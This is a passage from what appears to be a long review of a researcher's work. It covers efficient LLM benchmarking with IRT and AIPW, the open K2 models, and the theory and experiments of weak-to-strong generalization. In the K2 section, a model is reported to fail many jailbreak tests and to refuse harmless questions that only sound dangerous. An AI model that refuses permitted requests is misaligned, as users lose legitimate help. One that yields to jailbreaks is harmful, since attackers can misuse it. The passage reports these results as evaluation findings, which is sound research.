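| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Winogrande | Pronoun puzzles | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| ARC | School science | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
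| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Maia Polo and colleagues found that random sampling would need more than 400 questions to match gp-IRT on MMLU, and 200 on AlpacaEval. The table slightly understates the error, because the team made five versions of each question set and released the one that did best on the same models used to measure the error. This is a mild case of the selection problem that Sun's early work addressed. The paper reports an average error of about 2 points across all five versions.

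That is accurate enough to follow a model's progress during training or discard weak candidates, but not to reliably rank two models whose true scores differ by one point. On MMLU, the error stayed within about 4 points for all but one of 99 test models.

### When the new model is stronger

The released question parameters come from answers collected in January 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause errors and recommended refitting the parameters regularly. They also tested the method on the most recent models in their data, covering about three weeks of releases in the main experiment and three months in another, and the error hardly changed. But a model released three months later is not necessarily better than all its predecessors, so these results are limited evidence of how well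 the method works on stronger models.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested stronger models directly. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with answers from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment they split the models at random, fitting each method on three quarters and testing it on the rest. In the other they fitted on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%. The average errors with 100 questions, in percentage points, were:

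| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random sampling with regression | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| p-IRT | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| gp-IRT | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 2.3 | 2.8 |

On similar models, gp-IRT clearly beat random sampling, but it did no better than a simple regression that predicts the full score from 100 randomly chosen questions. On stronger models, the regression failed badly, and gp-IRT did only about as well as random sampling. The main risk for gp-IRT's users is therefore overconfidence, since they would expect an error of about 2 points and get one of more than 3.

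The formula suggests why this happens. If every earlier model failed a question, the data show that the question was too hard for them, but not how much ability it requires. So the predictions are least certain for the questions that distinguish a very strong model from a good one.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, avoids most of the problem by checking its predictions. It predicts each of the new model's answers from earlier models' results on the same question. Suppose the new model gets 70% of the 100 questions right, and the predictions average 68% on those questions and 71% on the others. The sample was apparently harder than the rest of the test, so AIPW raises the estimate by almost 3 points, to about 73%. The estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true score as the number of questions grows. Poor predictions make it less precise but don't prevent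 it from converging.

Zhang and colleagues also write that no method outperforms random sampling with twice as many questions, even on similar models. Their averages do not fully support this, because their best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for 100 random ones. The statement does hold for gp-IRT, which only matched random sampling with twice as many questions, both when it used 50 questions and when it used 100. This is a smaller reduction in questions than Maia Polo and colleagues found on MMLU. The difference may be partly because some of the 19 benchmarks are so small that 200 questions cover much of the test.

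A newer study, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), reached the same result on seven data sets from the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the test models were stronger than those used for fitting, random sampling beat every method except AIPW, and the confidence intervals for AIPW and random sampling overlapped.

Item response theory has worked better for describing models that researchers have already tested. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applied its simplest version, the Rasch model, to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the hidden test data, the Rasch model assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct 83% of the time.

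*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) introduces a method for predicting benchmark scores from earlier models' responses, even if those models did not all answer the same questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each predicted score is, partly from how much different predictors disagree.

For a model that is likely to outperform earlier models, the evidence now favors a larger random sample, or AIPW if enough earlier answers are available. The 2024 method is still useful for repeated checks on models similar to those already measured, as long as someone keeps its parameters current.

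### Prompts, skills and machine graders

A model's score also depends on the wording of the question, so a ranking based on one prompt can reflect the prompt as much as the model. Maia Polo and colleagues had already applied item response theory to this problem, using eight LLaMA models and 15 prompt templates. Much of the same team then developed PromptEval, a method designed for it, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024).

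Testing 200 phrasings on 1,000 questions would require 200,000 answers. PromptEval collects only some of these answers and estimates the rest from what the phrasings and questions have in common. According to the paper, it gives accurate results with the number of answers needed for two to four single-prompt evaluations, which is 2,000 to 4,000 in this example. Because it estimates the whole distribution of scores across phrasings, a user can compare models by their median score, or by a low quantile that shows how they do when the wording is unfavorable. The results still depend on which phrasings the evaluator includes, and the paper leaves open how to choose them.

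Sun lists two related papers from NeurIPS 2025, both with Maia Polo as first author. *Sloth: scaling laws for LLM skills to predict multi-benchmark performance across families* models scores on whole benchmarks rather than single questions. It treats a model's scores as the result of a few latent skills and relates those skills to the model's size, so that it can predict scores on several benchmarks at once. Predicting a larger model's scores from those of smaller ones is also extrapolation, so the results on stronger models are a reason for caution here too.

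*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments: Understanding and Narrowing the Gap* addresses a different source of error, bias in the language models that often grade open-ended answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, has GPT-4 compare each response with a reference response. Zhang and colleagues note that these graders tend to prefer models similar to themselves. A short version of such a test can reproduce the grader's judgments almost perfectly and still be wrong if the grader is biased. The paper models the difference between human and machine judgments to correct for it.

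### The K2 models

Sun also helps build language models through his post at MBZUAI. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model released with its training data and the history of its training run. The report lists Sun as a core contributor to the data for mid-training, the stage that extended the model's context and exposed it to more reasoning, and to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) presents six successors with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. It lists Sun as a core contributor to the data for pre-training, mid-training and post-training, and Yurochkin as a lead in all three areas. Neither report describes Sun's individual tasks or lists him among the contributors to evaluation.

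The K2 team chose the mix of pre-training data for the newer models by predicting how well a full-scale model trained on it would score on benchmarks, instead of relying on scores from small trials.

The open release is also relevant to Sun's explanation of AI failures. If models fail on inputs unlike their training data, outsiders need to see that data to investigate a failure properly. The K2-V2 report similarly argues that it is hard to trace a model's strengths and weaknesses to their origins without the training data.

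But anyone, including the malicious actors Sun mentions, can download and modify an open model. He does not discuss this trade-off on his research page. In safety tests on 14,700 prompts, K2-V2 gave the desired response 86.4% of the time. More than half of the data sets on which it scored below 80% were jailbreaks. It also refused many harmless requests, scoring 0.11 out of 1 on a test of questions that merely sound dangerous. For K2-Horizon, the team recommends that a person oversee any consequential action the models take as agents. The team adds that the models' safety scores are probably optimistic, because the simulated attackers did not adapt to the models' defenses.

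## A transfer-learning theory of weak-to-strong generalization

People align today's language models by writing and rating answers. If models become more capable than their supervisors, the supervisors will miss some of the models' mistakes and add some of their own. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a way to study this problem in advance, using a weak model in place of the human supervisors. Its researchers trained a small model such as GPT-2 on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels alone. GPT-4 outperformed the small model on a variety of tasks, an effect OpenAI called weak-to-strong generalization. However, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) note in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4 did better when trained on true answers.

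OpenAI supported Sun's work on a mathematical theory of weak-to-strong generalization with a $102,000 Superalignment Fast Grant from July 2024 to June 2025. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for aligning models more capable than people. Sun has written two papers on the theory with Seamus Somerstep, the doctoral student he advises with Ritov. Yurochkin co-wrote both papers, and Banerjee and Maia Polo co-wrote the first.

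### Right concept, wrong answers

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a kind of distribution shift. A pre-trained model can answer a question in many ways, for example as an encyclopedia or a pirate would. Which kind of answer it gives depends on a latent concept, an unobserved variable. Aligning the model means getting it to use the right concept without losing what it knows.

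In the mathematical version, a question is a vector x and an answer is a number y. Each concept k has its own coefficients βₖ, and with probability αₖ the strong model answers

y = βₖᵀx + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². The aligned model would always use one target concept, with coefficients β\*. The weak teacher also uses the target concept, but it makes mistakes. A noisy teacher adds random errors to the right answers, while a biased teacher uses the wrong coefficients, βʷ. The concepts' coefficient vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The teacher's alignment a is the inner product of βʷ and β\*, which lies between 0 and 1, and βʷ is at right angles to every other concept.

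The main example uses a pirate persona. Somerstep and colleagues told Falcon 7B, a small open model, to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in fluent pirate speech but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman, the correct answer.

### Why training on weak labels falls short

In this model, training on weak labels is a regression on the teacher's answers y′ with a penalty for moving away from the source, meaning the strong model before training. The source's average coefficients are βˢ = Σ αₖβₖ, and the estimate minimizes

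(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ′ − βᵀxᵢ)² + (η/2)‖β − βˢ‖².

The penalty represents the fact that fine-tuning is usually brief and changes only some of the weights. The published definition has a minus sign before the penalty, which would push the estimate away from the source. This is evidently a misprint, since the text describes shrinkage toward the source and the proof uses a plus sign.

According to the proof, the estimate averages out to a blend of βʷ and βˢ, with weights 1/(1 + η) and η/(1 + η). If the teacher is biased, both ingredients are wrong, and the blend generally is too. Proposition 3.2 states that the expected squared error is at least

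[ε_w² + η²ε_s² + η(1 − α\*)(1 − a)] / (1 + η)²,

where ε_w² and ε_s² are the squared biases of the teacher and the source, and α\* is the weight that the source gives the target concept.

Suppose the source divides its weight equally between two concepts, so that α\* is 0.5 and its squared bias is 0.5. The teacher has alignment 0.8 and squared bias 0.4. With η = 1, the lower bound on the error is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4, or 0.25. The exact error is 0.275. The bound is smaller because the proof drops a factor of 2 from the last term, but it is still valid. More weak labels don't reduce the error, and the best choice of η reduces it only to 0.271.

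An error of 0.275 is still lower than the teacher's 0.4 and the source's 0.5, so although the proposition shows that weak training cannot reach the target, it does not show that weak training makes the model worse. The result also depends on the teacher's errors being systematic. If the teacher is only noisy and there is no penalty, the estimate is right on average, and enough data will correct it.

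Real models can do worse than the example. When Somerstep and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for words that rhyme with "instruct", it listed words including "conduct" and "construct". After fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, it replied in pirate dialect that it would instruct the user to come up with rhymes, but gave none.

### Label refinement

Label refinement uses the weak teacher's answers only to show what kind of answer is wanted, which they can do clearly even when they are poor material to learn from. The developer sets aside a few of the teacher's question-and-answer pairs and puts them in a prompt, followed by a new question. The strong model, not yet fine-tuned, answers it. The developer repeats this for the rest of the training questions, then fine-tunes the strong model on its own new answers. With some of Falcon's other answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered the Billy the Kid question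 in pirate dialect and named Paul Newman.

The theory assumes that the strong model handles the examples in its prompt like a Bayesian statistician. It starts with the weights αₖ, treats the examples as independent, and shifts weight toward the concepts that fit them best. It does not know that the examples come from a flawed teacher. The question is whether it can still find the right concept, and Theorem 4.3 shows that it can. Up to a constant, the expected error is at most

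dσ²/n_re + Σ (αₖ/α\*) exp(−ρ n_ICL),

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts, d is the dimension of x, n_re is the number of refined answers and n_ICL is the number of examples in the prompt. For a biased teacher, ρ is a²/(36σ²). For a noisy one, it is 1/(16(σ² + σ′²)), where σ′² is the variance of the noise that the teacher adds.

Because a is squared in the exponent, halving the teacher's alignment quadruples the number of examples needed. With σ² = 1, reducing the exponential factor to 0.01 takes about 260 examples if a is 0.8 and about 1,040 if a is 0.4. The experiments used between two and five, so the bound shows how the requirement grows but not how many examples to use. If the source gives the target concept almost no weight, the ratio αₖ/α\* makes the bound very large, since the examples used in refinement can only bring out a concept that the model already has.

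### Experiments with personas, mathematics and explanations

Somerstep and colleagues used four small models (Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B) as teachers, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students. For the persona task, the teachers answered 100 general questions as pirates. The students then took the 100-question *tinyBenchmarks* versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2.0, with no instruction to talk like a pirate. GPT-4o graded each answer ten times for content and style, on a scale from 1 to 10.

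Weak training lowered the content scores substantially, and lower-quality labels did more damage. Refinement kept them close to or above those of the untrained student. The team also compared refinement with two of OpenAI's own improvements on weak training. In bootstrapping, the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The other improvement adds a term to the training loss that reduces the teacher's influence when it is unsure. That requires access to the model's weights, so the team substituted a proxy, giving each training question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the student itself. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini with Llama 2 as the teacher:

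| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Auxiliary-loss proxy | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

Bootstrapping produced a student model that sounded convincingly like a pirate but was often wrong, while the proxy produced one that was accurate but barely picked up the style. On TruthfulQA, refinement came close to the better score for both accuracy and style, though its style scores depended on the teacher. With Falcon as the teacher, they were only 5.70 on TruthfulQA and 4.10 on AlpacaEval. Refinement also transferred a style without lowering accuracy in a third task, explaining science through analogies.

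Mathematics is a harder test because the student has to become more accurate, not just stay accurate. The teachers were first trained on correct solutions. Weak training did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo with any of the three teachers on the GSM8K or MATH data sets, and often made it much worse, whereas refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement beat weak training, but the gains over the untrained model were small. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that stronger students may need more sophisticated methods.

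During refinement, the strong model can also infer the wrong concept. One experiment aimed to get models to write more stories about women in 52 male-dominated jobs. The training data were biographies of real women with factual errors inserted. When the team prompted the strong model to infer the values behind these biographies, it inferred hostile ones, because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements, so the team just asked it to improve each biography. After training on the improved versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about women 96% of the time, up from 71%. Its accuracy score was 9.03 out of 10, compared with 8.97 before training and 7.80 after training on the uncorrected biographies. But some errors survived. One improved biography still credited the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen with a system that saved the crew of the *Arctic Explorer 13*, a stranded ship invented in the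 corrupted version.

### The limits of refinement

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned less from refined answers than from answers written by GPT-4o. This gap led Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues to ask in a sequel, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), whether a better method exists. They require a consistent estimator of the target and a nontrivial problem, meaning one where neither the strong model's data nor the weak labels would be enough on their own.

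In a more general model, where the target can itself be a mixture of concepts, they prove that both weak training and refinement are inconsistent. Weak training fails for the same reason as before, and refinement fails because the strong model sometimes misidentifies the concept. Suppose the target is 70% one concept and 30% another, and the strong model correctly identifies the concept behind its examples 90% of the time. The refined answers then use the first concept with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, and collecting more of them doesn't correct the error.

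This does not contradict Theorem 4.3, where the error from wrong concepts vanishes only as the number of examples in each prompt grows. The sequel keeps that number fixed while the number of training questions grows, so the chance of misidentification never falls to zero. Theorem 4.3 also assumes a single target concept, and longer prompts may not solve the problem when the target is a mixture. The first paper's Bayesian formula for the strong model treats all the examples in a prompt as coming from one concept. A long prompt with 70% pirate answers and 30% plain ones would therefore push the model toward whichever concept fits the whole prompt best, not toward a 70/30 mixture.

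The consistent alternative identifies the concepts explicitly. It fits one mixture model to the strong model's data and another to the weak labels, then matches each weak concept to the nearest strong one. The final estimate takes each concept's proportion from the weak teacher and the answers from the strong model. In the example, the teacher's data would show that 70% of answers should be pirate answers, and the strong model would supply good answers.

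Somerstep and colleagues describe this procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It assumes that the mathematical form of the mixture is known and that each concept in the weak data is closer to its true counterpart than to any other. It may also need a lot of data. For mixtures of regressions, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes about 256 times as much data.

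They tested a simplified version on the pirate task, again with four small teachers and GPT-4o-mini as the student. The source was a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona. The team clustered the strong model's answers, found the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and fine-tuned the student on it. Weak training reduced accuracy, and refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. The identification procedure transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. The test was easy, however, because the strong model already produced good pirate answers and the procedure only had to find them.

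### Theories in which weak training helps

Other researchers have proved that training directly on weak labels can work. In the simplest result, Charikar and colleagues suppose that the student picks the function closest to the teacher's labels from a convex set, one that contains every blend of its members. If the true function is also in the set, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

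where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem: the student is the teacher's projection onto the set, so moving from the teacher to the student also moves toward the truth. In their experiments, the gain was close to the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification.

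This is compatible with Proposition 3.2, as the earlier example shows. If the student can choose any linear function, it can copy the biased teacher exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee a gain. If the student can choose only blends of the two concepts it already has, the blend closest to the teacher is 90% target concept and 10% the other. The misfit is then 0.38, and the error falls from 0.4 to 0.02. Somerstep and colleagues use the same kind of projection to motivate refinement, although nobody can compute it for a real language model because the concepts are hidden. The theories differ on weak training mainly because of their assumptions about whether the student can copy the teacher's mistakes.

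Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, rule out copying by assuming that each wrongly labeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. To reproduce one of the teacher's mistakes, the student would then have to disagree with the correct labels on many neighbors. If the teacher labels a review positive when it contains "incredible" and negative when it contains "horrible", a student that only counts words can adopt the same rule, but one that starts from a good representation of whole sentences improves on it. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this theory and trace the gains to examples with both an easy pattern, which the teacher recognizes, and a hard one,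 which only the student can learn.

In Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024), the student fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, but the space has so many dimensions that the mistakes have little effect on new predictions. The student's accuracy rises with the number of weak labels even when the teacher is barely better than chance. But a biased teacher's errors, as in Proposition 3.2, all point in the same direction, so they do not average out.

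More recent papers find that training on a weak teacher's labels helps only up to a point. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a nonlinear student with a linear teacher. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but in their experiments it lost this advantage if training continued until it fitted every label. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform a teacher with the same capacity and training rule if it has enough weak labels to learn from, but not so many that it inherits the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of language models in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

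Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to reconciling the two sides. They tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models and found that students began to outperform their teachers only after enough pre-training. In their theory, the student improves until it reaches a limit set by the teacher's bias. The need for enough pre-training fits Sun's view that weak labels bring out abilities the strong model already has, and the limit resembles the floor in Proposition 3.2.

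The two sides also use different standards of success. For OpenAI and in most of these theories, the student succeeds if it beats its teacher. Somerstep and colleagues argue that it must also beat its own untrained version, since a developer has no reason to train a strong model on weak labels if it was better before. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed this test in mathematics after training on weak labels and passed it after refinement. Consistency is a separate, stricter standard. In the worked example, the weakly trained student beats both its teacher and its untrained version but never reaches the target.

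Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why it is hard to know in advance which case applies. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest mistakes. They prove that unlabeled data alone cannot always determine whether training on weak labels will help or which teachers to trust, but that adding a limited number of correct labels can. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach to the remaining gap between weak and true labels. It uses a model's internal activations to identify the weak labels that are likely to be correct.
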